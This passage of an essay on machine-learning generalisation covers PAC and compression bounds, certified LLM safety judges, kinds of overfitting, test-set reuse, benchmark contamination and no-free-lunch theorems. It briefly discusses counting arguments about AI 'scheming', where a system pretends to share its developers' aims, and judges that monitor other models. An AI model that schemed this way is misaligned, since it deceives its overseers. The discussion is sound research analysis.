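A compression bound covers the compressed network, which is not always the one people use. In the linear example with noisy inputs, deleting the noise weights leaves a rule with a small error and a good bound, but doing so does not yield a good bound for the original rule. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier bounds on compressed or randomised networks may have succeeded because those changes removed the irregularities.

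### Certificates for language-model judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) closed this gap in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* by certifying the compressed model that a team would run. A judge here is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and decides whether the response is safe. Lamb and colleagues started with existing judges of up to eight billion weights and trained only an adaptor, a small set of adjustments to those weights. The original model is part of the prior, so only the adaptor's bits add to the penalty.

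Adaptors of the standard kind, called LoRA, took up between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest dataset. Their bounds were vacuous in every test, even with about 300,000 examples. The most compact adaptor that Lamb and colleagues designed has a single trainable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, it stores each number in two bits and adds one 16-bit scale for all of them, which makes 80 bits. By the simple formula above, 80 bits add about one percentage point to the bound when there are 300,000 examples, and about 21 points when there are 792. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula. These are their results for one judge with eight billion weights:

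| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, standard adaptor | Test error, compact adaptor | Certified maximum, compact adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

On the largest dataset, the certified maximum is close to the test error. The judge with the standard adaptor made fewer errors on all four datasets, but its certified maximum was 100% on each. A team that wants a certificate of this kind has to accept a somewhat worse judge.

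A held-out test does not require that sacrifice. Lamb and colleagues found that the held-out guarantee became tighter than the certificate once they set aside about 10% of the examples in the two small datasets, or 1% in Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two guarantees stayed within three percentage points of each other. The certificate is most useful to a team with too few labelled examples to spare any for testing.

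The certificate also holds only if nobody used the sample to build the original judge. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between their datasets and the judges' earlier training data, but an undetected overlap would invalidate the result. The certificate applies to the short adjustment that the team learned from the new sample, and does not explain why the original judge was any good.

The same-distribution assumption still applies, so if someone changes the model that the judge monitors, its instructions or its mix of prompts, the team must compute a new certificate from new data. Reinforcement learning needs separate bounds because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

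One weakness of the excuse that a failed network was outside its guarantee is that whoever makes it has to name the guarantee. For a large network trained in the ordinary way, this is unlikely to be a useful PAC bound known before training. It will usually be a held-out test, which covers only that network and not the learning method.

### Whether the old theory is enough

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning doesn't require rethinking generalisation, partly because much simpler models behave in the same way. One example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, because using the higher terms would increase the penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms to fit the noise. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method,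 also reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. Wilson gives a similar account of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows.

In Wilson's view, a model with an enormous hypothesis class can still generalise if it is biased towards simple rules within that class. VC dimension does not account for this bias, but PAC-Bayes and compression bounds do, and their basic ideas are decades old. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which enormous networks are simple. Wilson answers that the length of a network's shortest description is such a measure.

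LawrenceC admits that "killed" is an exaggeration, and limits the claim to complexity measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on properties of the algorithm that don't depend on the data. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, so they mostly agree about what the random-label experiment ruled out. They disagree about the prospects for the rest of the theory. In the comments, LawrenceC does not expect classical approaches to work and compares them to Lord Kelvin's estimate that the sun was about 20 million years old, far younger than the fossil record implied. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy, and no refinement of the physics he knew would have corrected his estimate.

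Wilson has the better case on the narrow point, because a precise measure exists that distinguishes real labels from random ones and gives informative bounds for some large networks. But how far a network compresses is known only after training. The bound also does not explain why training produces compressible networks, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem more biased towards simple solutions. Valiant's definition gives a sufficient sample size in advance, but compression bounds do not give a useful one for these networks.

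There are also limits on how accurate such bounds can be. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) asked in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* whether a bound could be close to the true error for every distribution and every algorithm. Suppose that a class can label a set of images in every possible way, and that the sample contains half of them. One algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same rule, which happens to be correct and so has zero true error. Another picks at random among the rules that fit the sample and gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error is about 25%. Both can output the same rule from the same sample. An estimate based only on the sample and the rule would then be the same for both algorithms, so it must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points for one of them.

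Knowing the algorithm helps, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns some part of a sufficiently rich class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every distribution. They conclude that anyone proposing a tight bound for large networks should state which distributions it is meant for, or what it assumes about the algorithm. They acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere.

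These theorems do not contradict Wilson. A compression bound is valid for every distribution but informative only when the network both fits its data and compresses well. The judges with standard adaptors did not meet both conditions, and they had the lowest test errors but the worst bounds, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network has overfitted.

### Predicting errors instead of limiting them

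*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict what typically happens from a network's design, data and training rule. It would aim for accurate predictions of the average case, whereas classical learning theory aims for rigorous limits on the worst case. It would describe broad quantities such as test error, as statistical physics describes a gas without following every particle.

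Simon and colleagues see the beginnings of such a theory in several existing results. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly and can calculate how others behave as their width approaches infinity. They have also found simple empirical laws, such as the steady fall in a model's loss as its size and training data increase. Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to make predictions that experiments can refute, and they want its limits stated openly.

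In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), LawrenceC finds the reviewed paper's case for some theory stronger than its case for a broad or useful one. The main practical result so far is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as a network grows, which LawrenceC notes engineers could have found by experiment or from toy models. Most of the other work explains regularities people already knew about.

If the programme succeeds, a team could estimate before training how much data a network is likely to need, whereas the classical formula requires hundreds of millions of examples. Because the estimate would describe a typical network, it would not guarantee a limit on the error of the particular network the team trains.

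## Three meanings of overfitting

Loose bounds cannot show that a large network has overfitted, so anyone who says that it has needs to point to measured performance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, note that people often use "overfitting" as an umbrella term for any unwanted drop in performance. At least three different failures fall under it:

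- Sample overfitting: the model has fitted accidents of its training sample, so it does worse on fresh cases from the same source.
- Test-set overfitting: developers have chosen models by their scores on a public test set, or its answers have leaked into the training data, so the score on that set is too high.
- Source overfitting: the model relies on a regularity that holds in the training distribution but not in the place where someone uses it.

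Each can occur without the others. Suppose that half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, on the photo-sharing site and everywhere else. Three invented classifiers would then have roughly these accuracies:

| Classifier | Training photographs | Public test set | Fresh photographs, same site | Photographs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores its training photographs | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
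| Best of 1,000 random guessers | 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks for a logo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The first classifier is the memorising program again. A team gets the guesser by writing 1,000 programs that answer at random and keeping the one that scores best on a public test set of 100 photographs. Each program scores 50%, give or take about 5 points, so the best one reaches about 66% by luck. The logo classifier works on this site because a cat lovers' club stamps its logo on every cat picture here. No other site has the logo, so elsewhere the classifier answers "dog" to everything.

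A developer can look for each failure by comparing two scores. If the training score is well above the score on fresh cases from the same site, the model has overfitted its sample. If the public test score is well above the score on those fresh cases, someone has overfitted the test set. A lower score on photographs from elsewhere than on the fresh cases suggests source overfitting but does not prove it, because those photographs may be harder for any classifier.

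*Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) turns the comparison between training error and held-out error into a statistical test for sample overfitting. A model overfits by ε if its training error is more than ε below its true error. If the training error and true error are within ε/2 of each other, the chance that the training error and the error on m held-out cases differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−ε²m/2). With 10,000 held-out cases and ε = 0.05, that chance is less than one in 100,000, so a gap of more than five points is strong evidence of overfitting. Schmidt adds that distribution shift can also produce a positive result. The developer therefore has to know where the held-out cases came from.

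### When fitting noise does little harm

A good model can have a large gap between training and test accuracy. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified every training image and 89% of the test images correctly, so it overfitted by 11 points on Schmidt's definition. A network that scored 80% on both would have no gap, but it would be less accurate on new images. Yet a standard textbook that Wilson cites warns against any model that makes no training errors, saying that it has overfitted and will usually do badly on new cases. A small calculation shows how a model can fit noise perfectly and still predict well.

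Suppose that every plank in a timber yard is 100 cm long, and that a worker measures two of them as 101 cm and 99 cm. The worker also records some irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each plank, such as whether the date was an even number. These facts are as random as coin tosses, and we write them as +1 or −1. A learner predicts the length of a plank as

a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d,

where the x's are the d facts, and a and the b's are adjustable. When several settings fit both measurements exactly, the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squared b's.

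If the two planks differ on k of the facts, the solution is a = 100, with a b of +1/k or −1/k for each of those k facts and zero for the others. On the first plank the k terms add up to +1, and on the second they add up to −1, so the learner reproduces both wrong measurements. On a new plank the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The typical error is 1/√k cm. Two planks differ on about half of their facts, which gives these results:

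| What the learner can adjust | Fits both measurements exactly? | Typical error on a new plank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it predicts 0) | No | 100 cm |
| a only | No | 0 cm |
| a and one fact on which the planks differ | Yes | 1 cm |
| a and 100 facts | Yes | about 0.14 cm |
| a and 10,000 facts | Yes | about 0.014 cm |

As the model grows, its error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks when the model has just enough adjustable numbers to fit the data, because a single fact then has to account for all of the measurement error. With 10,000 facts, the learner spreads the measurement error so thinly that it hardly affects a new prediction. Researchers call this benign overfitting because the model has fitted the noise with little harm to its predictions.

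The preference for small b's is essential because, with 100 facts, there are also exact fits with enormous b's that cancel on the two measured planks but give absurd lengths for others. Even with this preference, the noise isn't useful. The learner that adjusts only a is still the best in the table, partly because two errors happen to cancel.

Wilson shows the same curve in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, as its layers get wider. He traces double descent to at least 1989, three decades before it became known as a puzzle about deep learning. In his account, as the model grows, the training data determine more directions in the space of weights until the model can just fit every example. As it grows further, a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data can be changed slightly with little effect, and these settings tend to generalise better.

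### Counting the bad solutions

Among all the functions that fit a training sample, those that fail on new cases vastly outnumber those that succeed. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope examine what follows from this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their target is an argument about "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims. It holds that more goals would lead a system to scheme than not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope construct an argument of the same form about overfitting:

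1. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new cases.
3. There are therefore more functions that overfit than functions that generalise.
4. Other things being equal, training will select one that overfits.

Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems and generalised to test problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions agree with the training set. Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 of them get even half of the remaining problems right. Wider networks also usually do better, although step 4 implies that they should do worse because they can represent more functions.

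Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so a limit on what they can represent does not explain why they generalise well. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a validation set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-way test where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%.

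Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We could divide a die's outcomes into its six faces or into its countless possible orientations in space. The second choice gives equal probability to orientations balanced on a corner, where a die almost never comes to rest.

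Critics replied that the argument goes wrong at an earlier step. Training selects weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Suppose that a network can store 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers takes up 4 million of them, the other 4 million can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of the table. A procedure for addition that needs only 10,000 bits has 2^7,990,000 versions, so settings that generalise are far more common than settings that memorise. However, a real network has a fixed structure, so arguments about programs of different lengths may not apply to it. Wilson does report an experiment that supports the critics. Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew weights at random until a network had a low training loss, and that network generalised about as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

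Other critics said it had been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had the evidence. Researchers had encountered overfitting often enough to develop methods against it. Also, finding that one worry was mistaken does not settle whether a different worry is mistaken.

The addition example refutes the inference in step 4, but it concerns only sample overfitting, because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. Belrose and Pope also say that training performance predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, citing John Miller and colleagues. A critic pointed out that the graph they cite compares accuracy on held-out data from one source with accuracy on data from another. It contains no training scores, so it cannot show whether the networks overfitted their samples.

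### From no guarantee to failure

The blog essay *The illusion of generalization* starts from the same enormous capacity and suggests that deep networks do not really generalise. Its argument has four steps:

1. Let N(n) be the number of ways in which a hypothesis class can label n cases. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error is a reliable method only if log N(n)/n tends to zero as n grows.
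2. Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, N(n) is then 2^n, and the ratio is always 1 if the logarithm is to base 2.
3. No formal guarantee therefore covers these networks.
4. Their generalisation is therefore an illusion.

The second step goes beyond what the experiments show. A network of fixed size has a finite number of settings, so it cannot produce every labelling of an unlimited number of cases, and the ratio tends to zero as the number of cases grows. With 50,000 images, however, the classical bound is still vacuous.

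The step from 3 to 4 is the serious error. A guarantee that holds for every distribution needs the condition in step 1. When that condition fails, the method can do badly on at least one distribution, but this does not mean that it does badly on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The plank learner with 10,000 facts could have fitted any two measurements, yet its typical error was about a seventh of a millimetre.

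Hoeffding's inequality gives a held-out test an inductive guarantee, whatever the distribution. The essay also maintains that a finite test set gives no such guarantee, because the true error covers infinitely many points and rare extreme cases could lie outside the sample. But each mistake counts as one, so no rare case can distort the average very much. Unforeseen kinds of cases are a real worry if the source of the data changes, but that problem is not sample overfitting.

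The essay raises the doubt that good test scores could be misleading if information from the test data leaked into the choice of model. Such leakage was possible with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because researchers had compared their networks on the same images for years.

### Reused test sets

In theory, reusing a test set can inflate scores a great deal. If the public test set has 10,000 photographs instead of 100, the best of 1,000 random guessers scores only about 51.6%. But if the team reverses the answers of every guesser that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote scores about 60% on the public test set and still 50% on new photographs. With 10,000 guessers, it would score about 79% on the public test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the guarantee for a test set becomes exponentially worse in the number of models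 when developers use earlier scores to design later ones.

Many researchers thought this was happening in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) said that results on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, frequently revealed significant overfitting to reused test sets.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original image sources and selection instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

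The rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the early network AlexNet came 64th on both. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Later models' advantage therefore grew on the new images, whereas it would have shrunk if their progress had come from fitting the old test set.

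Recht and colleagues therefore suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Paid workers had picked the candidate pictures for ImageNet that showed a given object. When the researchers used only the pictures that most workers picked, the models scored on average 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. When they tried to match how often workers picked the original images, the models scored 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both cases, so the difference of about 14 points came from a detail of the selection procedure.

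Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that that matching was itself biased. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the estimate of how often people would pick it was noisy, and matching on noisy estimates can favour harder pictures. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they examined remained unexplained.

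A rebuilt test set cannot fully separate the effect of reusing the original test set from the effect of changing the data's source. Recht and colleagues conceded that reuse might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the private part once, to decide the winners.

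Roelofs and colleagues compared the two parts in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and scores were as likely to be higher on the private part as on the public one. Five had larger differences, but these had unusual features, such as a split that was not random, a test set of only 90 examples, or recordings from just seven people. Among the top tenth of entries, the differences were usually below one point. A stricter statistical test still found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, so there was probably some test-set overfitting. They did not analyse changes in rank, because nearly tied entries can swap places by luck. They concluded that reusing the test sets had not invalidated the competitions' results, and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

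Developers seem to avoid the worst case because they don't use test scores the way the voting trick does. *The Ladder* (2015) describes a leaderboard that updates a score only when a new entry is clearly better than the best so far, and proves that such a leaderboard resists overfitting. Developers who pay attention only to clear improvements follow nearly the same procedure without meaning to.

Smaller validation sets remain a risk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for good training settings. Such a search can end with settings that do better on validation data than ones it found earlier, but worse on new cases. This happened in about 40% of the searches. Neural networks were among the more susceptible methods. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits of the data, greatly reduced the problem.

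### Leaked answers in language models

The evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet is reassuring when developers learn only a score from each attempt. Language models, however, train on web text that may include the test questions and their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: training data can include the benchmark's own files, practice questions modelled on it, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores.

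Estimates of how much has leaked vary widely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination for Llama 2 in over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It also cites a study that found contamination of up to 91.8% across popular multilingual benchmarks. These figures measure overlap, not how many points a model gained from it.

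In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported more direct evidence from 20 benchmarks. Given only part of a test item, some base models (those not yet trained as assistants) reproduced the rest of the question and the reference answer. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap between training and test data can affect models differently, and that inflated scores need not reorder a leaderboard. But the stable rankings of 2019 are no longer a good reason to trust a public ranking of language models.

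Developers have also abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark in which a model has to fix 500 real problems in code from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

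Contamination is a form of overfitting and makes a model look better than it is, whereas a faulty test is not overfitting and makes the model look worse. When a benchmark has both problems, its score is hard to interpret because it could be too high or too low.

### Whether source overfitting deserves the name

A clean test set would not reveal that the classifier relies on a logo, nor would a small generalisation gap, because the logo predicts the label in every new photograph from the site. People who say that the classifier has overfitted are comparing this real regularity to an accident of a sample.

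We can make that comparison exact by treating websites as draws from a larger population. The team has 10,000 photographs but only one website, so the logo is a chance feature of a sample of one. The team should therefore apply the usual remedies to websites, by collecting photographs from many of them and holding out whole websites for testing. If the team takes each of the 370 photographs in the earlier finite-class example from a different, randomly chosen website, the same PAC formula limits the average error across the population of websites.

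This is the best reason for keeping the name, but it depends on having a population of sources to draw from. A team that knows only that the classifier may someday be used on different data has no such population. If the change is extreme enough, as when people swap the words "cat" and "dog", every accurate classifier fails, and it would be absurd to say they had all overfitted.

The name can also lead people to the wrong remedy. More photographs from the same website would help against sample overfitting, but they would only confirm that the logo predicts the label. A stronger preference for simple rules might make the problem worse, because looking for a logo is much simpler than recognising a cat.

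*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* raises a broader objection to such borrowed terms. The essay compares training a large network to teaching a student a skill, rather than to fitting a curve to a sample. In classical statistics, mixing data from two distributions can make fitting harder, but large networks tend to benefit from varied data, much as a student loses nothing by practising algebra as well as calculus. If a student can solve only problems worded like those in the textbook, a teacher would say that the student has not finished learning, not that the student has learned the textbook too closely. This is only an analogy, but it fits the logo classifier well, because the classifier has learned nothing about cats.

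We can therefore fairly call a failure "source overfitting" if we can say which sources the model should handle and show that another rule would have done about as well on the training source and better on the others. Otherwise, "failure under distribution shift" is a better term because it describes the drop in performance without assuming a cause. Recht and colleagues had some of the evidence needed to claim source overfitting. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that gave the models most trouble as on the original ones, so at least part of the difficulty lay in what the models had learned.

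## The argument that the guarantee excuses failure on new distributions

To say that a model has overfitted its source is to blame the way it learned. One way to reject the charge is to point out that the PAC guarantee never covered the new source. Written out in full, the reasoning might go like this:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a method will do well on a distribution unrelated to its training data.
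2. People can fairly ask of a method only what someone can guarantee.
3. Good methods deliver what someone can guarantee, which is a low error on the training distribution.
4. So when a good method fails on a different distribution, the fault lies in the data collection.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed here defends all of it. The closest published claim to premise 2 is in Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. They hold that we can reasonably demand only that a standard learning algorithm do as well as possible relative to the hypothesis class its user supplies. But they are answering sceptics who think that no learning algorithm has any justification, and they do not use the point to excuse failures after a change of source. They note that the guarantees for such algorithms rely on independent draws from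 one distribution and do not extend much further.

The closest forum discussion to this argument is a 2015 comment thread under *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), a post about the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. One commenter, whom others address as eli_sennesh, wanted safety guarantees in PAC form, under which a system would, with probability at least 1 − δ, depart from what it had learned from its sample only a small fraction of the time. The commenter thought such guarantees "quite doable". Another, YVLIAZ, replied that this was "overhyping the PAC model", because the model covers only supervised learning and ignores time, and because even classes as simple as finite automata are not learnable in it. The first commenter agreed that more complicated settings were an open research problem, but wanted to see a proof before calling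 anything impossible.

Neither of them mentioned a change of distribution, but two others in the thread came closer. Manfred argued that an AI system can take more actions as it becomes more capable, so good behaviour when it has few options is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has many. jacob_cannell answered that the tests would have to cover the situations the system will meet over its expected lifetime, and that detailed simulations could do this for, say, a self-driving car. Like the reconstructed argument, this answer makes success depend on choosing the right cases, but jacob_cannell offered it as a plan for testing, not as an excuse for failure.

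### Why nobody can cover every new distribution

Premise 1 has the best support. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two rules give different predictions for 2030. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" includes a date, but Goodman argued that this depends on the vocabulary one starts with. He defined "bleen" as blue until that date and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

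The same puzzle arises for a cat and dog classifier whose training photographs all have a red top-left pixel. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule outputs x, while a rival rule outputs x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

| Photograph | x | y | Answer of the rule x | Answer of the rule x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
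| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | Dog | Cat |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of photograph, and a neural network can represent both rules about equally easily. One could even describe the hypothesis class so that the XOR rule is the natural one, and a learner that started from that description would choose it. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even when both distributions, the sample and the hypothesis class are fixed, the learner's success still depends on which hypotheses it favours by default.

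Ordinary smooth curves can also behave this way. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes two smooth, simple processes that differ by only about 0.0016 between −π and π, but by about 230 between π and 3π, roughly 100,000 times as much. If the training data are noisy and come only from the first interval, no method, including cross-validation, can reliably choose between the two processes until the sample is very large. Smoothness is often enough for learning within the range of the data, but it does not determine the curve outside that range.

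The "no free lunch" theorems establish a more general result by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning, from earlier mornings alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions for classifiers, showing that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set when we average uniformly over all possible problems.

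Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with larger numbers. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the observations just as well and gives f(0) = 9.

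The usual advice to choose from a small hypothesis class does not favour one function over the other, because each belongs to a class of only 361 hypotheses. Experience with earlier problems does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems and find that a complete record of the past ones rules out no possibility for the next.

The usual objection is that the uniform average is a strange assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that under a uniform assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They prove that a preference for simple problems lets some algorithm do better than guessing, though they call their result "extremely weak". Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the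 uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. In his view, the theorems show that anyone who prefers one method to another must be assuming something about which problems are likely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer the weaker statement that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This statement needs no average and resembles Tang's version of the theorem. It is enough for premise 1, but it does not show that new distributions are especially difficult, because it applies even when the source never changes.

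Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that gets labelled examples from the training source and unlabelled examples from a new one, as if the team could see the clinic's pictures but not the correct answers. In one of their constructions, the inputs are points along a line at multiples of a tiny step. The training source produces only odd multiples, all labelled 0. The new source produces only even multiples, which are either all labelled 1 or all labelled 0.

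The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Its rule is right about each new point in exactly one of the two cases, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem is that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

This happens even though the two sources are very close together on the line and every possible input keeps one fixed label, so fixed labels are not enough for a guarantee. In a second theorem, Ben-David and colleagues prove that also assuming that some rule in the class does well on both sources is still not enough. But earlier work had shown that a guarantee is possible if the two sources produce similar inputs, as judged by the rules in the class, and one of those rules does well on both. So premise 1 is true only because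 it contains the word "unrelated".

Guarantees for related sources can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the sources are related. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect.

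### Expecting more than anyone can guarantee

According to Premise 2, if nobody can guarantee a result, nobody may ask for it. Another example from Ben-David and colleagues shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. Training inputs are spread evenly across this range. The correct answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again from 0.9 to 1. The new source produces only inputs between 0.9 and 1, and the learner has seen some of these without labels.

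One learner simply minimises its training error and puts the cut-off at 0.7. Another gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs, and puts the cut-off at 1. Their errors are as follows:

| Learner | Training source | New source, labels unchanged | New source, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises training error | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Weights examples by resemblance | 20% | 0% | 100% |

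Neither learner can have a guarantee that covers both versions of the new source. But if the team has good reason to think that the labels will keep their meaning, as "cat" does when a camera changes, they can expect the second learner to do far better. They can also fairly criticise the first for not using information that was available. The possibility that the labels had reversed would be an odd excuse for an error rate of 100%.

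Premise 2 also faces a dilemma about what counts as a guarantee. The PAC guarantee assumes that future cases will come from the training distribution, which nobody can prove in advance. If a guarantee counts only when it needs no such assumption, people may ask nothing of a method, even on its training distribution. If such assumptions are allowed, the assumption that labels keep their meaning should be allowed too, and people may then ask for some success on new distributions.

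People already expect networks to perform better than anyone can guarantee. The classical bounds for large networks are vacuous, so if premise 2 were true, a team would have no grounds to complain about a network that misclassified 40% of new photographs from the site where its training photographs were taken. But any team would complain, because other networks trained on the same photographs do much better.

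Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more carefully that a learning algorithm need only find nearly the best rule in its class, and that whoever chose the class is responsible for whether it suits the problem. This division of responsibility works for straight lines or small decision trees, but they acknowledge that separating the method from the model is much more contentious for deep learning. A network's design and training procedure strongly influence which of many well-fitting rules it ends up with, so a bad choice among those rules is at least partly due to the method.

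Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a standard that would serve better than premise 2. We should want predictions that are not much worse than those of any method "we could plausibly use". It doesn't matter if we do worse than a method with the test answers built in, since nobody could have written it without knowing them. They propose this standard only as a response to the no-free-lunch theorems, but we can also use it to assign blame. A method has a good excuse for failing if every accessible alternative would also have failed, but not if a familiar alternative would have succeeded, whether or not anyone had a theorem about either.

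### A kept promise and a 50% error rate

Premise 3 may overstate what a low error on the training distribution achieves. Suppose that 95% of the training distribution is type A cases and 5% is type B, and that a classifier gets every type A case right and every type B case wrong. Its true error is 5%, so it satisfies a guarantee of at most 5% error, and a large held-out test would confirm the figure. If the classifier is then used where half the cases are type B, its error rises to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers.

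In this example, no label has changed and no new kind of case has appeared. As with the classifier that failed on night photographs, the promise limited only the average error. A second rule makes the problem clearer:

| Rule | Error on type A | Error on type B | Error on the training distribution | Error when half the cases are type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Second | 6% | 0% | 5.7% | 3% |

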